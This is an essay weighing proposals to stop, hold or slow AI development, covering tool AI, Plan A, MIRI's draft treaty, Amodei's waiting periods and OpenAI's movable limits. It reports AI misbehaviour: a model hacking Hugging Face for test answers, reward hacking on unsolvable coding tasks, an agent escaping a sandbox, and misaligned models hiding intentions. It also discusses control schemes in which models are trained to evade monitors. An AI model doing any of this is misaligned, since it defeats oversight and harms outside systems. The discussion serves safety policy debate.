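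Neither example shows that tools can supply almost everything people want from AI, but the case for stopping may not require that. Under the marginal rule, the acceptable risk depends on how much tools are worth compared with AGI that goes well. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay that builds on Aguirre's, natezsharpe quotes Amodei's October 2023 estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. At a 25% risk, stopping is better if tools are worth more than 75% as much as AGI that goes well. That threshold rises to 90% at a 10% risk and 99% at a 1% risk.

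The word "almost" in Aguirre's claim therefore matters most to people who think the risk is small. Amodei's 25% estimate covers more than extinction, so it probably makes the case for tools look stronger than it is. Someone who thinks AGI would be worth ten times as much as tools should favor building it at any risk below 90%, at least if the only options are to build it now or never.

### The pull towards agents

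Customers tend to want AI that can act autonomously. Someone who asks an AI to plan a trip would usually like it to book the flights too. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents also end up more intelligent than tools, which is a bigger problem for Aguirre. An agent can choose what data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to search the internet or use other software, and good choices improve its answers. Gwern concluded that a world where AI is limited to tools would be highly unstable.

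Events since then support Gwern. The time horizons that METR measures seem to have started growing much faster with the first reasoning model, which Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes as roughly the first model trained as an agent. Both people and machines get further by working through a problem step by step, adjusting as they go, than by trying to answer it immediately.

According to *Tools want to become agents*, even a tool that only makes plans may lead its owner to turn it into an agent. Suppose a company asks the tool for the best way to reach a goal with the company's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to give it money and permission to act. A manager would still have to approve the plan, but might well do so if they trusted the tool and were in a hurry.

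Aguirre grants that pushing hard on one of his properties tends to raise the others. He suggests training systems that have a limited ability to plan ahead or that avoid questions about what to do, but either approach would make them less useful. His better reply is that he never expected customers to choose tools on their own, which is why he wants caps and liability. Gwern's argument is strong against voluntary restraint but much weaker against a law. Still, if autonomy makes AI more intelligent, a law that limits autonomy would sacrifice some intelligence too, and "surprisingly little" starts to look optimistic.

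### The agents of 2026

When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, most AI systems acted only when instructed. By late 2026, agents were finishing week-long programming tasks, and no collection of narrow tools had been able to do nearly as much.

This is more damaging to von Wendt, who expected specialised programs to do the work, than to Aguirre, who permits general systems. Present models also fall short of Aguirre's full AGI, given how poorly they did on METR's tests of judgment. They best fit a category just below it, AI that does most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy, which he would regulate strictly but not prohibit. But in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, he called tools "probably manageable" only as long as they stayed comparable in power to the best systems of the time. He worried about mass impersonation, lost jobs, personalised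 manipulation and help with chemical weapons. Models have since become much more capable, so his reassurance no longer applies to them.

Stopping at tools would now mean restricting existing AI as well as declining to build more. That is possible in principle, because the same model can either carry out a task or propose each step for a person to approve. But if a week-long task involves 2,000 steps and a person spends a minute checking each, the checking takes 33 hours and uses up most of the time the AI would have saved. Checking only the 50 most consequential steps takes less than an hour, but somebody has to know in advance which steps those are.

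Keeping a person in charge can also sacrifice some of a system's accuracy. Sánchez found one randomised trial in which doctors made open-ended diagnoses from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which is no real difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors might gain more with practice or a better design, and one trial of an old model isn't conclusive. Taking the doctor out of the decision also doesn't require AGI. Sánchez describes an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases, and although it is autonomous, it is so narrow that Aguirre would have little reason to object.

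### How long a limit must last

Critics of a ban argue that even if tools would be enough, a single project anywhere, in any decade, could undo everyone else's restraint by building an AGI that nobody can control. Rival developers and states have strong reasons to try. As chips and algorithms improve, the necessary computation might eventually fit in an ordinary office, and few people would accept the surveillance needed to police every office.

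This would be close to decisive against a plan that had to work forever, but Aguirre's does not have to. He says the caps would provide "valuable time", and he leaves open that people may later build AGI they can genuinely control, or even decide that machines should run the world, once they understand AI well enough and have discussed it globally. By the earlier definitions, his proposal is a hold with a distant condition. A limit that eventually fails can still be worth having. If research halved the risk every ten years, a limit that lasted twenty years would give researchers time to cut a 20% risk to 5%. They would make much less progress in that time if they need more capable models to learn how to control them.

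Aguirre argues that waiting is the safer mistake, because a failed rush to AGI could end everything, while after a delay "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is true of a delay of two or three years, but over several decades many people now alive would die before AGI arrived unless AI tools saved them. Aguirre admits that some cures would come later without AGI, and calls this "a real cost".

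## The case for holding at expert-level AI until more is shown to be safe

A long delay would lead to fewer deaths if AI could keep finding cures in the meantime. Expert-level AI should be good at this, since it would match the best medical researchers and companies could run millions of copies. It might also do much of the safety research needed to end the delay. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, calls this level a "sweet spot". He thinks such AI would be weak enough for people to control and strong enough to transform the economy.

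Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their proposal in July 2026 as a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. They recommend its main policies and try to predict what would happen if governments adopted them. The scenario's growth and employment figures describe that future, which they think is unlikely.

### A deal between the United States and China

In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028. The next year the United States and China agree to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which recursive self-improvement produces superintelligence within months or a few years. Developers stop training new models for about six months while the two governments set up inspections to detect cheating. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate, according to Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario but speaks for himself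 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Developers would also have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could look for dangers and rival companies could catch up. The plan is for many companies in several countries to have similar AI, because a single company or government far ahead of the rest might be able to seize power. If the deal collapsed, the governments would destroy the computing capacity built since it began. Otherwise the next race would start with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as the one they had stopped.

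Developers could have reached expert level in 2030, but under the deal they reach it in the mid-2030s and stop there. Companies can run more copies of their expert-level AI and find new uses for it, but they are not allowed to make it more capable. The hold lasts about five years in the scenario, until 2040, though Alexander writes of spending about ten years at this level.

The authors also sketched some alternatives, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours. Under Plan D, the default, companies race to superintelligence as fast as they can. Under Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months at most, so that it stays ahead of China. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to gain more time. In the authors' versions of all three, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify that it is complying. Plan S, or "shut it all down", bans new models but lets people keep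 using existing ones.

Like Aguirre, Kokotajlo expects a lot from existing AI. He thinks even Plan S would bring changes over the next 20 years as large as those the internet brought, but he expects expert-level AI to do far more.

### Growth during the hold

His economic argument is that expert-level AI would amount to a new working population. The human population grows by at most a couple of percent a year, but the AI population would grow as fast as factories could make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year.

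Suppose AI does 1% as much work as people do, and that this amount doubles every year. In the first year, total work rises by only 1%. After almost seven years, AI does as much as people, and the next doubling raises the total by 50%. Once AI does ten times as much as people, another doubling raises it by 91%. If output grows in proportion to work, the economy is soon almost doubling every year, even though no AI system has become more capable. The real economy would probably grow more slowly, since factories also need land, energy and raw materials.

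In the scenario, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, before the hold begins. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and making companies pay for permits. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, the world economy grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and most people live on a "citizens' dividend" funded by the permits. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. That 64-fold rise is far faster than the economy's growth. The dividend is pegged to computing power, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to how well people would live.

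A hold can be justified with much less than this. An economy growing 10% a year doubles about every seven years, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Alexander thinks people who object to slowing AI would get more growth under Plan A than they now expect without it, as well as a cure for cancer by 2035. He accepts that if AI were on course to produce only some useful inventions in the 2040s, he would be wrong about everything and a deal would hardly be needed.

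### Using AI to make AI safe

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could learn to align a superintelligence within a decade. He wants expert-level AI to help them, but at first they would not know whether to trust it.

They would therefore begin with *control*, meaning safeguards that work even if an AI system wants to cause harm. Models from several other companies would monitor everything each model did. Testers would train models to evade these monitors, and engineers would fix the weaknesses the tests revealed. Alexander adds that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. Kokotajlo thinks control can work at human level because a human expert can still judge whether the AI's work is right.

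Researchers would then try to make the models honest by changing how they train them, observing the results and studying the models' inner workings. Developers neglect some of this work when they are racing. For example, models now train partly on coding problems that nobody can solve as intended, which rewards them for cheating. Developers could take the time to remove these problems. They could also keep using models that reason in readable English, even if models whose reasoning people can't read were five times as efficient. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that with a couple of years and a huge investment, developers could probably build AI that was honest as far as they could tell, though they could not be sure how it would behave in situations they had never tested.

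This AI would then look for more reliable methods, such as new designs whose honesty people could prove mathematically. Kokotajlo imagines a billion copies thinking 100 times as fast as humans. Together they would do 100 billion years of expert thinking every year, and he finds it plausible that they could solve the problem in a few years. But some experiments take a long time however fast the researchers think, and people would still have to tell sound solutions from ones that merely looked convincing.

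He expects all this to take more than a few months because a misaligned model may hide its intentions until it is too late to stop it. Passing a test would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe. Researchers would probably also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design.

If a model did make progress towards escaping, the authors would try to bargain with it. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reviewer calls this overconfident because nobody knows whether the AI systems of 2035 would keep their promises.

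### When the hold would end

Alexander expects people to end the hold in two steps. First, once they are very certain that expert-level AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give it the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. The second step, building superintelligence, has to wait for an alignment method that will provably work on something far more intelligent than people. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the first step, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story, and he would wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

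The authors would also extend the hold indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. But they argue against Plan S on the grounds that no deal is likely to last for many decades. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, a nuclear treaty that Russia and the United States let expire in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine. Alexander also worries that a government could use hidden chips to build superintelligence in a little over a decade, and that better chips and algorithms would make the deal harder to enforce. He thinks waiting until 2100 would be much safer after the handover, because trustworthy AI could then prevent many of these problems. But if alignment remained unsolved, there would be no trustworthy AI to hand over to, so an indefinite hold would be most likely to collapse in the case where it was most needed.

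Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still prefers the plan to racing, because he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions.

The 15% covers the whole plan, from the first agreement to superintelligence, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from resuming. Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous model by mistake, which he thinks is most likely early in the deal, when they have the least experience. If so, a good part of the risk would come before the hold begins.

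### Stopping well before expert level

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, reports that some readers consider Plan A far too slow and others still too fast. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would stop much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft treaty, which would also begin with the United States and China. It would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The upper limit is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. People could keep using existing models and develop narrow AI such as self-driving cars. The treaty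 would also restrict research into more capable general AI, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits.

The MIRI researchers set the limits this low because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Developers who approach the danger gradually may find out where it begins only by going past it, and that mistake would be hard to undo. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it and for what, as well as training, which is much more intrusive than controlling training alone. The researchers particularly want to stop before AI can automate AI research.

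They accept that using AI to solve alignment "might work", but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable AGI would be more dangerous. AI that can solve alignment might therefore already be too capable for people to control, in which case the sweet spot doesn't exist. Plan A assumes that AI becomes useful enough before it becomes uncontrollable. Confirming this would require building AI much closer to expert level, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

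The draft treaty also proposes a hold, but its conditions for ending it would take longer to meet. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits only after alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree on which methods work, and once strong controls on misuse are in place. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades.

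Kokotajlo says MIRI researchers he has talked to expect officials to approve AI that only seems aligned, so that nobody ever reaches honest expert-level AI. He thinks people probably would reach it if they carried out Plan A really well. The two sides also disagree about how long governments can keep an agreement.

A hypothetical comparison shows how much this second disagreement matters. Suppose a shutdown needs 30 years of human research to succeed, Plan A needs ten, and either fails if the agreement collapses first. If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. Plan A is then better as long as people have at least a 36% chance of handling expert-level AI safely. If the annual chance of collapse is only 1%, Plan A is better only if people have at least an 82% chance of handling it safely.

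Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades. One of the scenario's authors told the AI Futures Project's readers in a written discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A reader suggested using the extra decades to make people more intelligent so they could solve alignment themselves. The author replied that raising most people's intelligence that much was almost impossible within 30 years.

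Scher and colleagues believed their limits would work if governments adopted them in 2025, but warned that AI progress could make them less effective. A year later, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The limits on training may therefore no longer be enough, because existing models could help people find ways around them. This is a problem for the treaty as drafted, but it also supports the argument for stopping early, because developers had begun to automate AI research before anyone could measure their progress with much confidence.

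### Dangers at expert level

Even models below expert level have escaped their developers' control. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, to look for the answers. Its only goal seems to have been a high score. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that later systems would have longer-term goals, such as increasing a company's profits every year, and could fail far more ambitiously.

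Alexander responds that secure data centres and constant monitoring could contain models at the level of top human experts, though not a superintelligence. These measures would make it hard for a model to copy itself and escape. But these models would do most of the work in the economy, including designing machines and advising politicians. A misaligned model could do great harm through that work without leaving its data centre, so the plan depends heavily on whether the monitors notice such harm.

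People could also misuse expert-level AI. Kokotajlo thinks well-funded defenders with better AI could stop most criminals but might not stop a terrorist who uses AI to create a deadly pathogen. Spreading similar AI among many companies and countries makes it harder for one group to seize power, but also gives more people access to expert-level knowledge of biology. In the scenario, governments confine AI-driven industry to closely monitored zones partly for this reason.

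A billion copies of an expert-level AI, each working 100 times as fast as a human, could accomplish more than any human organisation, even if no single copy was more capable than the best people. A ban on superintelligence would achieve little if a company could get the same results by running enough of these copies.

Kokotajlo suspects that most of the danger comes from changes in how AI works, rather than from running more of the same AI. For example, a new design might defeat existing safety methods. This is a fair reason to treat a billion expert-level AIs differently from one superintelligence. A person can usually follow an expert's reasoning, but might have no idea why a superintelligence's plan would succeed.

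That advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. To check everything that those billion experts did, every person on Earth would have to do about 12 years' worth of work each year. A hold would keep each system's work within human understanding, but people could examine only a tiny sample of it and would have to rely on AI to check the rest.

### Whether people would keep waiting

Rapid growth might make people more patient. If AI had already cured most diseases and made nearly everyone rich, a superintelligence would have less to add, and under the marginal rule people should accept less risk to get it. AI advisers might also help voters understand the danger, and reliable lie detectors might make it harder for politicians to cheat on the deal.

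But rapid growth could also turn countries against each other. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much, and China might try to overtake it by building superintelligence. This is one reason the governments in the scenario limit growth. Kokotajlo expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary". He expects existing political factions to be destroyed and rebuilt, so the leaders who inherit the deal might have little in common with those who signed it.

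Countries would also be more tempted to leave the deal as they built more data centres. The researcher Tom Davidson has therefore proposed limiting new computing capacity while letting algorithms improve. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable, but points out that governments can't uninvent an algorithm, though they can destroy data centres. He would also rather have spare computing power, because the safest AI designs may be much less efficient.

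The threat to destroy data centres might not be believable either. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, suggested that governments might refuse to wreck their own economies when a deal broke down. Kokotajlo agreed that they might back down if a new American president decided to build superintelligence and the risk seemed small. He argued that even then the world would be better off for having made the deal, because people would have had several more years to study the danger.

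The AI Futures Project has tried about ten versions of Plan A in role-playing exercises, with players acting as governments, companies and AI systems. The results were better on average than in games without a deal, but misaligned AI took over in roughly two of them. In one, governments cut computing power so sharply, without making research public, that alignment researchers made little progress for several years. A new administration then lifted the limits and raced to superintelligence. Ten games among people who already take these risks seriously are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest a hold is hard to sustain when it produces little progress on safety.

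## The case for continuing at a slower pace

Amodei opposes stopping at any level of capability and wants developers to continue more slowly instead. Under the marginal rule, his position requires that more capable AI would be very valuable and that a fairly short delay would make it much safer. Most of his critics dispute the second claim.

### Why slow down now

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying such behaviour in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of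 capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

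The essay appeared on September 12, and by that evening the heads of three rival developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, though the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know they had only wanted regulation that suited them.

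Amodei partly acknowledges a difficulty with his plan. He says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He wants a year or two for alignment, which is longer than he thinks American companies can slow down without being overtaken. He would need China to slow down as well, through an agreement or the limits on chip exports that he also supports. Lifland criticises the November essay for saying so little about international coordination.

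### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

The November essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace overall. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compared the speed limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

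Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own before it uses a new model to improve the next. In a passage quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), Amodei argues that even this prevents the tightest form of the loop, in which that work starts immediately. The wait also gives people more time to study the model first. Anthropic can still use the model for safety research during those two weeks. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

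Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

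Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Outsiders can't tell how long the gap between models would have been without the pause, which is the kind of question embedded evaluators could settle.

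### OpenAI's pauses and movable limits

OpenAI has twice interrupted work on advanced models over safety concerns. In August it halted training of an advanced model because of concerns about security and alignment, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". At a staff meeting reported that month, Altman talked about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

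On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

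Constantin reports on thresholds that developers could pass only with adequate safeguards. The first would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

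Reece sums up the difference between the companies by saying that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it becomes. Developers under only a speed limit would still reach superintelligence eventually, and developers under only OpenAI's limits could advance to the first threshold as fast as they liked.

### How much time the measures would buy

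Lifland and his colleagues used their forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. The 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, under the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it remained in effect throughout this period of rapid progress. These are medians with wide uncertainty.

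In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining had a much smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods during the delay, so the training run can use whatever they have found by the time it starts.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results from a separate run of the same forecasting model. In that run, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. If the newest model made research 3 times as fast as people working alone, and the previous one made it 2.7 times as fast, ten months of work with the newest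 model would take about eleven with the previous one.

Four months is far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice for longer waits. Amodei prefers to block models until their safeguards catch up, but Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Blocking a model requires somebody to decide how dangerous it is, and Lifland expects those decisions to be contentious because the science of risk assessment is immature.

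### When a pause buys most safety

A few months might matter more at one stage of development than at another. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan formally models this question for the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Other forecasts of such a disaster, some covering much longer periods, range from 5 to 25%.

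The developer in Gan's model divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, which compete for the same chips. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save capacity for existing ones. In the model, safety research produces knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. A month of it at the usual level of spending removes 8.3% of all later danger.

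Running a model is dangerous for as long as it operates, and training a stronger one adds a further danger. Slowing down therefore has a cost, because people spend longer exposed to each model on the way. A pause is worthwhile only if the safety research done during it removes more danger than the waiting adds. Gan writes the value of pausing for a month as

*mA* − *w*,

where *A* is the danger still ahead, *m* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *w* is the danger of standing still for a month.

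At the start of the period, *A* is 1.386, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe, since Gan measures danger on a scale where a total of *H* means a 1 − e^(−*H*) chance. The first models are not very dangerous, so *w* is only about 0.002. With *m* at 0.086, a month's pause reduces the total danger by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 72%. From about month 16, the same pause would increase the risk, because the current model is by then dangerous to keep running and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

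Longer pauses reduce the risk much more. If the developer pauses for a year at the start and moves its capability researchers' chips to safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. Anthropic's six-week delay resembles a very short pause of this kind, except that its capability research continues.

Amodei's remark about bacteria suggests a reason to delay a pause, which is that safety research might be more productive later, when researchers have more capable models to study. Gan tested this by letting the productivity of safety research triple over the period, and pausing at once was still best. Waiting helped noticeably only if half of what researchers learned early also stopped applying to later models. In that case, the best time to start the pause was about nine months in, with a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once. On these assumptions, a developer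 that pauses too early loses little. This doesn't support the 2023 calls for a pause, because Gan's period begins with AI that can already do all the work of software engineers.

The results are less favourable to waiting periods. Gan studies a similar rule, under which developers must do research with models several months old. This slows progress most near the end of the period, when capability is rising fastest and existing models are most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule strict enough to put development a year behind would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, the rule's effect ranged from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point reduction, while an early pause with extra safety research always reduced risk, by 21 to 68 points.

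Research models would have to be 21 months out of date to cause that one-year delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of only 60 days causes a delay of about four months, so the two estimates of how much such rules slow progress differ considerably. Gan also doesn't separately count one benefit Amodei wants from a waiting period, the chance for people to examine each model before it helps build the next.

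Governments might want to promise both that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that development will fall no more than a year behind, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. In Gan's example, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to meet the ceiling, which means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. Developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

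One plan does work under somewhat better conditions. Developers spend a year only on safety research and then follow their original path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of the chips instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. The chance of catastrophe is 8% or less, but customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive. If regulators knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a plan under which customers lose about 4% of the value of five years' services, instead of 13%, would be enough.

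Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Amodei is optimistic about it and Lifland isn't, and this disagreement explains much of the difference between proposals for a few months of pacing and proposals for many years of slowdown.

### Slowing down in fog

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks pacing is the wrong response even if it buys some time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and he had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h instead. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85 km/h.

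Häggström supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before AI escapes human control. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Even this assumes that nobody makes progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that the real delay would be less than half as long. Häggström grants that Amodei also recommends longer waits, but objects that Anthropic won't adopt them unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

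Amodei would reply that the dangers are not so hard to see. He says the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can see what is happening inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If developers can see danger coming, slowing down helps a lot, provided they slow down enough. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so at 50 km/h it needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 90, but at 85 it still needs almost nine-tenths. A driver who can see nothing can't tell when to brake, and so has to stop.

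The incidents of 2026 support both sides to some extent. Companies and outside investigators studied the agents' misbehavior before any agent did serious damage. But the Hugging Face agents had already attacked other systems by then, and a more capable swarm might not have left time to investigate.

The developers also argue that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful rivals. One of StanislavKrym's readers argued that Anthropic should not quit if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, compared with 60% if it leaves. But the race also affects the odds. If Anthropic's presence made everyone hurry enough to lower both chances by ten points, staying would give a 60% chance, the same as leaving.

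Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic makes up for this by drawing rivals into a "Race to the Top" on safety. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its own safety standards are "still woefully inadequate". He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's models in practice, but says Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that the same approach will work for superintelligence.

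### Whether a movable limit can be enough

Neither company has named a level of capability that it would consider sufficient. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, called OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

A sufficient level, as defined earlier, depends on how much benefit the next model would add. OpenAI's movable limits depend instead on safety and on the gap between AI and people, so they aren't sufficient levels. Developers could raise them even if the next model would be of little use to anyone.

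Letting the limit move is reasonable for someone who expects large benefits from more capable AI. Under the marginal rule, the right stopping point should change as safety research lowers the risk, and a fixed limit could deprive people of those benefits long after the danger had passed. But a movable limit restrains developers only if they sometimes fail to meet the conditions for moving it. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Without such rules, a developer that wanted to continue could decide each time that its safeguards were good enough.

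The risk of a serious mistake accumulates even if regulators make each decision carefully. Suppose that each time they raise the capability limit, there is a 3% chance that they have mistakenly approved a model that nobody can control. After ten increases, the chance of at least one such mistake is 26%. It would keep growing with further increases unless regulators got better at judging safety, whereas a permanent limit would cap it.

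Another problem is that OpenAI's limit on AI capability would rise with human abilities, and AI is now one of the main things that increases those abilities. If a scientist with an AI assistant counts as a more capable person, each improvement in AI helps justify the next. The limit would be firmer if it depended on what people can understand and check without AI, but it would then hold back even AI that other AI systems could reliably supervise.

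Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible has a similar weakness, because he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. Gan's work suggests one possible test. A developer could commit to pausing unless it could show that its safety research was reducing danger at some minimum rate. It would have to pause until it found a way to measure that rate.

Amodei has a personal reason to care about the harm waiting can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A limit strict enough to stop developers for several years could delay other cures.

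## The case for continuing for the sake of people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, which adds up to some 600 million deaths over ten years. If a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by ten years as a precaution might lead to more deaths than it prevented. Nick Bostrom has worked out this argument in more detail than anyone else.

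In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people should wait for superintelligence if they want to live as long and as well as possible. The calculation uses the *person-affecting view*, which counts the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen, but not those of future people whose existence depends on the choice. Bostrom does not hold this view himself, all things considered. In a reply to readers, he described it as one member of a "moral parliament" and said its implications are worth knowing even if other members outvote it.

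### Surgery or Russian roulette

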